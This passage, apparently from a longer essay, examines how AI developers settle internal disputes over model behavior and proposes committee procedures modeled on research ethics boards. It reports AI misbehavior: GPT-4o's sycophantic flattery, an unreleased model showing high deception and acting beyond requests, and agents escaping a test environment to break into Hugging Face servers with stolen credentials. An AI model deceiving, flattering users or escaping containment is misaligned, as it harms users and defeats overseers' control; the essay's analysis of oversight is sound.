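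Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI reports that "real consensus is often possible", especially when people write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. For example, people who agree that a model should be both honest and warm may disagree about what it should tell someone who is proud of a bad poem. The Spec allows politeness but not white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

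OpenAI doesn't explain who the stakeholders are, how many of them must agree, or what happens when they can't reach consensus. An outsider can't tell whether the legal team, for example, could veto a change that everyone else wanted. A small group of senior staff might settle the hardest questions, or the company might leave them out of the Spec, which by its own description does not cover every internal policy distinction.

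OpenAI has also considered objections from people outside the company. In one exercise, it collected the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and turned some of their disagreements with its Model Spec into proposals for internal review. It adopted some of the changes, deferred others, and set the rest aside "based on principle or feasibility".

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, not its Model Spec, governs whether the company may release a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under the April 2025 version, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the framework doesn't name them. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and doesn't have to wait for the group. The company's board, which has its own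 Safety and Security Committee, can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, whereas a university dean cannot approve a study that an IRB has refused. OpenAI's board could intervene afterwards, but it would have to act against the chief executive, possibly after the model had reached millions of people.

### Anthropic's constitution and Google DeepMind's councils

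OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 mainly for its model, Claude, and uses it in training. Anthropic credits the philosopher Amanda Askell with writing most of the text and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, with writing significant parts of it.

Anthropic also asked several Claude models for comments on Claude's constitution and made some changes in response. Under the constitution, Claude may refuse a seriously unethical instruction even if it comes from Anthropic, but it should object openly, without deception or sabotage. When the people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The constitution doesn't describe those processes, so it explains more fully how Claude may disagree with the company than how employees may.

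Anthropic had a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for severe risks. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Employees could anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, but this was less useful to those who thought a rule itself was wrong.

Google DeepMind described two internal review bodies in April 2025. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer then co-chaired, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends safety measures. Google has also published policy guidelines for its Gemini app, which are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents. Google does not appear to have published how either council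 votes, or any case in which members disagreed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public rules for behavior | Model Spec | Constitution for Claude | Policy guidelines for the Gemini app |
| Who writes or approves them | Dozens contribute; a cross-functional group approves | Named lead authors, with comments from others | Not public |
| Who handles severe risks before release | Chief executive, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Internal councils review; their voting rules are not public |
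| What happens if staff stay divided over behavior | Not public | Not public | Not public |

These documents describe how developers are supposed to make decisions. The few disputes that have become public, most of them at OpenAI, are better evidence of what happens when people disagree.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

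OpenAI had run automated tests on the update and looked for dangerous misuse. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users had also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The automated tests mostly looked good, and users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these doubts alone. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

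The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

The favorable user data was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also relied partly on these ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on them, so the test was a poor check on whether the model had learned to flatter. The testers' judgment was more independent evidence, even though they couldn't explain what was wrong.

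Testers' doubts are easier to judge in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and most of those doubts may turn out to be unfounded. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers express doubts about 90% of the flawed updates and a third of the good ones. An update they doubt then has only about a 23% chance of being seriously flawed. Whether that justifies a delay depends on how bad the flaw might be and how much harm the delay would do. Delaying a minor update by a week seems worthwhile to avoid a roughly one in four chance of encouraging rash decisions among hundreds of millions of people, but someone who thought the likely flaw was an annoying tone could reasonably disagree. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raise doubts or how often those doubts turn out to be right.

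The testers also had little formal power. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had tests for some kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. A tester with a vague worry about the model's personality therefore had to persuade someone to delay an update that had passed everything else.

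OpenAI promised to start treating problems with a model's behavior, including deception, hallucination and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user data looks good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early.

These changes affect which objections can stop a launch more than they affect who decides. OpenAI's account omits who approved the update, how many testers had doubts and whether any argued for a delay. Anyone studying an IRB that made a similar mistake could at least ask for minutes showing the vote and a summary of the dispute.

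### Adult content in ChatGPT

The dispute over adult content lasted longer and was more clearly about values. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for age-verified adults. Elon Musk's xAI offered an AI companion that could look like a young woman from an anime, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, ruled out erotica, saying "That's just not a service we're going to provide," as Fortune (2025) reported. Like ethics boards reviewing the same protocol, the companies reached different decisions about similar products.

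One known opponent inside OpenAI was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, whose team shaped the rules for ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any objections she raised. She calls the accusation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar. We can't tell from the public evidence which account is right.

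OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being also opposed the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that they were unanimous, and that one warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI did not drop the plan immediately. Because the group could only advise, its unanimity gave its opposition no extra formal force.

Another problem was that OpenAI's age-estimation system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder puts the number of minors using ChatGPT at 100 million a week, so if the same error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have got access. Better software could reduce that number, but a stricter check would probably also turn away more adults. Some opponents would have objected even to a perfect age check, because they worried about how sexual conversations with a machine would affect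 adults.

OpenAI delayed its erotic ChatGPT feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups. But OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video app, that week, so it may have shelved the feature partly to cut back on side projects. Investors have a kind of influence that employees and advisers lack, and no published record shows how much each group's objections mattered.

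The company decided to wait for long-term research before going further. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Opponents have what they wanted for now, as they do when an IRB defers a study and the investigator never resubmits it. Research could show whether erotic chatbots make people lonelier, but it is less likely to settle whether a company should sell a product that many people enjoy and that makes a few lonelier.

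### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

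This release decision depended on the model's behavior. It is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let such problems block a launch, though by then, deception by a much more capable model might have stopped a release even without that promise. The evidence was also easier to act on, because the model had done badly on alignment tests, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone at the company wanted to release the model anyway.

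In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. The same objection applies to the GPT-4o launch and adult mode, since OpenAI judged its own product in all three cases. The people who made the cautious choice in September could have decided differently.

### Meta's Oversight Board prints its minority views

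The Oversight Board created by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes far more about its disagreements. The board began taking cases in 2020 and reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds it through a trust, and its members do not work for the company. A panel of five members drafts each full decision, seeking consensus and voting if that fails. A majority of the whole board must then approve the draft. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider policy recommendations but must respond to them.

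When members of Meta's Oversight Board disagree, the published decision includes the minority's reasons. In September 2024 the board ruled on three Facebook posts containing the phrase "From the river to the sea", which refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. The majority found that people use the phrase in different ways and that these posts did not call for violence, so Meta was right to leave them up. A minority thought that after the attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta should presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly shows otherwise.

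The majority and the minority had read the same three posts but disagreed about what to do when a phrase means one thing to many who use it and something much more threatening to many who hear it. Readers can see this disagreement in the decision, and anyone who wants the rule changed can start from the minority's argument. The board doesn't reveal who sat on the panel or which side each member took, which makes it easier for members to dissent but harder for the public to hold them to account.

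The board can also refuse to settle a question that the company should have settled itself. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not allow for indefinite suspensions. It told the company to choose a proper penalty within six months, and in June Facebook set the suspension at two years.

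The comparison between the Oversight Board and AI developers has limits. The board can take up only a tiny share of the disputes people bring to it, and it can't stop Meta from launching a product. It also usually rules on a post that already exists, whereas a behavior rule for a chatbot covers millions of future conversations.

### Axon's vote on armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board considered products before their launch. In 2019, it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed.

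In 2022 Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers in situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the safeguards a trial would need and began preparing a public report.

On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones that could be installed in schools to stop such attacks. The plan was much broader than the use the board had just rejected, and it involved constant surveillance. Board members had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement, and they criticized it publicly afterward. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine members resigned.

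Smith instead presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion about preventing school shootings. He thought it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

Only eight members had voted against the original trial, so if all nine who resigned had taken part in that vote, at least one of them had supported it. The resigning members acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about drones, but they objected mainly to how the company had bypassed them. Board members who lose a vote can usually stay and try again, but staying is harder if the company disregards the board's votes.

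Advisers can resign only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to listen to them. Axon's board got the project paused, but only through a public confrontation, which worked partly because the members didn't depend on Axon for their careers. An employee who resigns, by contrast, gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also worry that the company will fire them. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who dispute its reasons. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate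 the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

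The three gave separate accounts of the dismissal. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

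On October 8, the safety researchers OpenAI had fired published a four-page letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about a model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

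OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and it may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more of that information or harming the people involved. But the fear the three describe doesn't depend on whether they broke the rules. Researchers who believe they could be fired for talking frankly to an outside evaluator may say less, even if OpenAI fired their colleagues for something else. The company could reduce that fear by explaining clearly what employees may tell evaluators. Repeating that the firings were not about safety is unlikely to convince people who already distrust OpenAI.

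The dismissals and Beiermeister's case show how little an outsider can establish when the employer investigates the complaint, decides the outcome and controls most of the evidence. They involve four people at a large company, and OpenAI gives other reasons in every case, so they don't show that it punishes dissent. Dissent on an IRB is also uncomfortable, as it was for the member who objected to a professor's recruitment plan, but members can vote no without the minutes naming them.

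### The December 2026 commitments

Two months later, on December 3, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the Trump administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for carrying out an accord they had signed in September. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor to check that its models are safe. By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce technical safety controls.

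Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of their boards meet by then to review whether they are complying.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The administration can fairly reply that the September accord had no dates at all, and that a public deadline makes it easier to notice when a company is late.

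The controls are supposed to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Those aims fit the Hugging Face incident well, and an auditor can check whether a model broke into a server. A decision about whether ChatGPT should write erotica would be much harder to audit, because there is no agreed standard to judge it against.

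None of the published commitments covers how employees may disagree with a decision or what protection they have if they do. An auditor who wanted to know whether testers had opposed a launch could find out only if the company had kept a record or the testers were willing to talk.

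## Applying committee procedures to model behavior decisions

A company could keep such a record by sending disputed behavior decisions to a standing panel with written procedures, much as a university sends studies to an IRB. It would have to adapt an IRB's rules, because an AI company differs from a university hospital in ways that affect how a panel should decide.

### How an AI company differs from a hospital

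Investigators don't vote on their own studies when an IRB reviews them, but an AI company proposes a new behavior, builds it, sells it and then judges whether it is acceptable. Employees often own shares, so a panel that excluded everyone with a financial interest would consist almost entirely of outsiders.

The company's mistakes also reach far more people. If a model has 500 million weekly users, a behavior that seriously harms one in 10,000 of them could hurt 50,000 people in a week, none of whom will have signed a consent form.

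A company can often reverse a decision about model behavior quickly. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. This is a good reason to try changes on a small scale. But reversing a change doesn't undo what users have already done because of it, and a user may have quit a job on the model's advice. The reversal may also hurt someone who has talked to an artificial companion every night for months and now loses it.

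A research board reviews a limited number of studies at each meeting, while people ask a popular model for new kinds of things every day, so a panel on model behavior can only decide classes of cases. A new feature can wait for the panel's decision, as a study waits for the board's, but an existing model will give some answer to the first person who asks. A deadlocked panel therefore leaves the current behavior in place.

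The Common Rule gives an IRB its power, but no comparable regulation gives power to a panel inside an AI company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that senior management can disband an internal board at any time.

### Which method suits which decision

Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all AI ethics boards to decide by voting. Voting suits reversible decisions where members know the facts but weigh them differently, such as how blunt a model should be by default. It fails if managers appoint members who already agree with them, because the appointments then determine the result.

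Schuett and colleagues also warn that a high voting threshold could bias a board toward inaction. If every change needs eight votes out of nine, two members can keep a harmful behavior in place. A better rule would make a risky behavior hard to adopt permanently but easy to suspend.

The same paper mentions quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel about a question by casting more votes on it, with each extra vote using more of their credits than the last. A psychologist could save credits for cases about emotional dependence, but a product manager could just as easily save them for launches.

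Consensus suits decisions with room for adjustment, such as the wording of a warning or whether a setting is on by default. A particular risk in an AI company is that members will reach consensus by agreeing to a vague rule. Nine people who disagree about romance can all accept that the model should "use good judgment about intimacy", which leaves the disputed choices to the model in millions of conversations. A panel could check for this by asking each member privately what the model should do in ten specific conversations. If their answers differ, they have agreed only on the wording.

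Deference to experts works best on questions of fact. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI was developing its adult mode, engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. A panel should generally believe engineers about such a finding. But engineers have no special authority on whether a company should sell legal erotica, and neither does a chief executive, whose opinion employees may find hardest to resist.

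Postponing a decision makes sense when the group could get evidence to answer the open question, such as how often an age check fails. But delay can also block a new feature without anyone having to defend a refusal, or let an existing behavior continue as if it had been approved.

Escalation makes sense when a panel is deeply split or when the only acceptable option is outside its powers. But in a company, each higher level tends to have more responsibility for revenue, which may influence its decision. Research boards avoid part of this problem through the one-way veto, which lets officials stop a study the board has approved but not approve one it has refused. A company could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

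### A trial at Stanford

The closest thing to a test of such a panel took place at Stanford. IRBs look for harm to the people in a study, so a lot of AI research never reaches them, even when the resulting system could harm people outside the laboratory. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the university set up an Ethics and Society Review to cover this gap. Researchers who wanted a grant from a large AI institute had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would address them. The institute did not release the money until the review was complete.

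At least two faculty members read each proposal, and each privately scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the projects with the highest scores. Researchers received the written comments without the reviewers' names or scores. If the panel wanted changes, its chairs handled the correspondence so that no reviewer had to argue openly with a colleague.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16, including all six of the large ones. It eventually supported all 41. The institute had kept the final decision for itself, but the panel never recommended against funding, so we don't know whether the institute would have followed such advice.

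One project aimed to detect stress in people at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The researchers first promised to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, they explained how they would protect their own data, which did not address what an employer might do later. They finally agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this commitment, though it wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

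Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their design. These results are encouraging, but some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. Panel members also disagreed about how aggressively to raise problems. Bernstein and colleagues found that panel members tended to act like reviewers, although they were supposed to coach.

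Companies have tried something similar for research. Microsoft set up an ethics review program in 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on individual subjects, and the Stanford team drew on it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies without grants to withhold could tie review to approving new staff positions. For model behavior, the obvious equivalent is withholding permission to launch.

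### Courts, vetoes and contested clauses

Nathan Darmon, a law student, and Tom Reed, a former staff member of the UK's AI Security Institute, propose in *Courts for AI Constitutions* (2026) that developers set up something closer to a court. Users would flag a response by pressing a button, and an AI system would pick out the few complaints that raise a new question. Five to seven full-time employees would choose which of these to hear, invite the public to submit arguments, and publish a ruling with reasons. The company would then use the rulings to train its next model, and current models could consult them.

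One committee ruling could guide a model in many similar conversations, which would help because there are too many to review individually. Businesses would also know in advance how a model is likely to treat their requests. However, training could make a model apply a ruling too broadly. For example, a model that learned from one case to avoid expressing affection might become cold toward a grieving widower.

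A model's constitution can record lasting disagreements that a court would have to resolve. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that staff could see which to revisit first. In a simulation, the proposed revision process tolerated bad actors making up half of the public participants, provided that 75% of the smaller deliberating body meant well. The simulation takes that body as given, although choosing it is the hard part.

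*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes panels with a binding veto, modeled partly on IRBs. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI. Predefined thresholds would trigger the veto, and the procedure would include appeals and protection against retaliation. The paper supports the proposal with a small mathematical model in which six organizations share responsibility for a decision. With the model's default values, only about 13% of that responsibility is enforceable without a veto, and 100% is enforceable with one. But the 100% is an assumption built into the model, so the model illustrates the argument without testing it.

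### AI models as reviewers

A model can read more complaints in an hour than a panel can in a year, so a panel might want models to do some of the judging too. The best recent evidence on models' judgment comes from a different task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers would match on 77%.

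With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model could not search the web.

The test provides little evidence of how well a model would judge disputes over values. Baig and colleagues needed a right answer to compare with, so they kept only pairs on which researchers felt strongly and gave clearly different scores. A panel meets because it has no such answer. A model that scored 100% would have shown that it shares researchers' taste in experiments, but it might still judge poorly whether lonely people should be able to buy simulated affection.

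The human half of the study is more useful to a panel. Researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% afterwards. The later figure counts only judgments that researchers felt strongly about, which may account for some of the increase. Agreement was always measured between researchers from different pairs, so partners giving in to each other could not have produced the increase. Some of the original disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

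Models could still help by finding earlier cases, checking a draft rule against thousands of old conversations, or identifying rules that conflict. But they shouldn't vote, because a developer's model has learned from the document under dispute and would add little independence in judging it. Nine copies of the model would probably all give the same opinion.

### An invented case: the romantic partner

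The following case is invented. A company is considering whether its assistant may play a romantic partner for adults who have verified their age. It already forbids this for minors, much as OpenAI has barred romantic language for users it detects as under 18, a change that Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes. The company's panel has nine members, four of them employees and five outsiders, including a psychologist. Its rules depend on how lasting a decision is:

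| Votes in favor, out of nine | Short trial | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | Goes ahead | Company may adopt it, with a review date |
| 5 to 7 | Goes ahead | Goes to the safety committee of the company's board |
| 4 or fewer | Refused | Refused, and executives cannot overrule this |

PIONEER's 80% rule would require eight of nine votes on a committee this size. Absent members count toward the nine, so nobody can pass a lasting change by holding the meeting while a member is away.

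Before any discussion, members write their positions and reasons on slips of paper. Five would allow the behavior, three would allow it with limits, and one would refuse it. A simple majority rule would let the five allow it without limits, but under these rules they need three more votes to make the decision last, so they have a reason to find out what limits the others want.

A non-voting staff member sorts the written reasons into facts, rules and values. The psychologist expects the feature to make lonely users withdraw from their friends, while another member expects it to comfort them. A trial could produce evidence on this. A third member worries about minors getting in. If 5,000 minors try and the age check wrongly passes 10%, roughly the error rate The Next Web reported for OpenAI's system, 500 will succeed. A check of identity documents that wrongly passed 1% would let in 50. Members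 also need to agree on a definition of "romantic partner" that excludes love scenes in a novel the user is writing.

The member who voted to refuse thinks it is wrong to sell simulated love to lonely people, even if they enjoy it and come to no measurable harm. No trial could settle that objection, so the staff member records it under values to keep anyone from spending three months trying to test it.

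A member who wanted no limits and one who wanted some draft a compromise together. The feature will be off until a user turns it on and passes a document check. The assistant will drop the role if the user mentions suicide, and will never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. There will be no explicit sexual content. The member who opposes the feature altogether asks to add a rule that the assistant must never act hurt when the user wants to leave. Everyone accepts this, but the objector still intends to vote no.

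The panel votes by secret ballot on a 90-day trial with 20,000 adults. It passes 7–2, with one of the original five joining the objector because they think the limits patronize adults. Seven votes are enough to approve a trial but not to make the feature permanent.

The panel postpones the lasting decision until June 15 and names the evidence it wants by then. The company must report how many minors gained access, how the assistant handled conversations that mentioned suicide, and whether users became lonelier than applicants randomly assigned to wait. Each member writes down in advance what result would change their vote. If the report is late, the company must stop admitting new users, which gives it a reason to report on time.

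In June, the report shows that average loneliness has hardly changed, but the heaviest users see less of their friends. The member who disliked the limits now thinks they work well enough and supports the feature, while the psychologist now opposes it, so the vote is again 7–2.

**Escalating the case.** With seven votes, the decision goes to the board's safety committee, which receives the draft, the report, the vote count and both dissents in the dissenters' own words. The psychologist's dissent is about heavy users, and the committee could address it with a daily time limit. The other dissenter objects to the product itself, so the committee can only accept or reject that objection. The committee may approve the feature, refuse it or extend the trial, but it may not drop any of the limits without sending the case back to the panel.

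The committee approves the feature for one year, with a daily limit. It will review its decision two months before the year ends so that, if the approval lapses, users will have time to prepare for losing something they may have become attached to.

### Giving the same file to a second panel

The company could test how much the result depended on these nine people by giving a second panel the same proposal and evidence. The second panel shouldn't see the first one's votes or reasons, which might influence it.

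If each eligible member independently has a seven-in-nine chance of supporting the draft, matching the share of support on the first panel, a second panel would have about a 97% chance of allowing the trial. On the lasting change, it would have a 60% chance of escalating the case as the first panel did, a 37% chance of approving it outright and a 3% chance of refusing it. The simple majority rule gives a much more consistent answer here because seven supporters are two more than the five needed to allow the trial, but only one short of the eight needed to approve the lasting change.

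The company would have to give the same case to two panels regularly, since one repeated case can't show much. If the panels agreed on 14 of 20 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The cases should also be hard, because panels that approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance.

Both panels could also agree because the same staff member wrote a slanted file for each. Having someone else prepare the second file from the original material would test for that. Comparing the two panels' reasons would show whether they had the same concerns.

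### Would the panel be too slow?

The experience of Meta's Oversight Board suggests that it might be. Darmon and Reed count fewer than 250 cases in five years, out of hundreds of billions of moderation decisions, and blame part-time members and rulings that apply only to nearly identical posts. The board's target for a standard decision is 90 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. The Oversight Board says its expedited procedure, which leaves out public comments to save time, can take from 48 hours to 30 days.

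Even 48 hours would be slow for a case like the GPT-4o update, where the problem was plain within two days of the full rollout, so a panel shouldn't be the first to respond. The company could let any senior safety employee on duty suspend a new behavior immediately and have the panel review the suspension within a week. IRBs let a single reviewer approve some studies but not reject them. The reverse is safer for an AI company, with one person able to stop a behavior but not to launch one.

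The panel would also have to choose its cases carefully. Under its *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), the Oversight Board leaves this choice to a committee that aims for consensus but needs only a simple majority to take a case. A nine-member panel that met often enough to hear three cases a week could decide about 150 a year. That is few compared with the number of complaints, but probably enough for the disputes that staff can't settle among themselves.

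### Would management control it?

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that independent overseers need funding the company can't take back and fixed terms it can end early only for cause. They also want the overseers to control their own membership and judge the company by standards it can't change at its convenience. Their colleague Suzanne Nossel makes a similar case for outside oversight of Anthropic's model in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*.

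Darmon and Reed would put their court inside the company, at least at first, because its members need to understand how models work and because outsiders can't change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These are good reasons to give the court technical staff, but weaker reasons to make its judges employees. An outsider can decide whether an assistant should say "I love you" without knowing how to train it to stop, just as a lay member of an IRB can object to a drug trial without knowing how to make the drug.

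Choosing outsiders has its own risks. Google closed an AI advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee should pick the first members and that the board should choose their successors.

Even a fully independent panel would be a handful of people the public didn't choose. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing a model's rules makes them transparent but not legitimate, because legitimacy requires democratic authorization. The article points out that Anthropic has shown that public participation is feasible. In 2023, the company asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a constitution and trained a model on the result. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council". Darmon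 and Reed doubt that people can usefully agree on broad principles from scratch and would ask them about particular cases instead. The romantic partner case would be a good one to start with, since people don't need technical knowledge to have an opinion about it.

### Would anyone listen to it?

OpenAI's advisers on well-being are a discouraging example. They unanimously objected to the company's plan for erotica, but their objections did not immediately stop it. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the group's role as advising and posing questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Sam Altman announced the plan hours after the company introduced the group, without warning staff beforehand.

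The Oversight Board has done better, because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. It also makes broader recommendations, which are optional. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 of these since 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it was already doing 74% of them. The last group makes the figure hard to interpret, because it doesn't require Meta to change anything. Meta can also make large decisions without the board. It replaced its American fact-checkers with user notes, and the board said afterwards that Meta had decided this "hastily" (Geo News, *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, 2025).

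Stanford's review had some influence because researchers could not get their funding without it. A company could get a similar effect by building the panel into its launch process, so that engineers can't release a listed kind of behavior until the panel has recorded a decision. An outside panel could also have a contract with the company, though Schuett and colleagues note that even a binding contract can't force a company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence of breaking it would be liability for the breach.

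Executives who control the launch process could also change it. Publishing the rule would make that harder to do quietly, especially if the company promised to report every override within 30 days, along with the panel's vote and the reasons for overriding it. Members could then cite these public commitments before resorting to resignation, the step most of Axon's advisers took.
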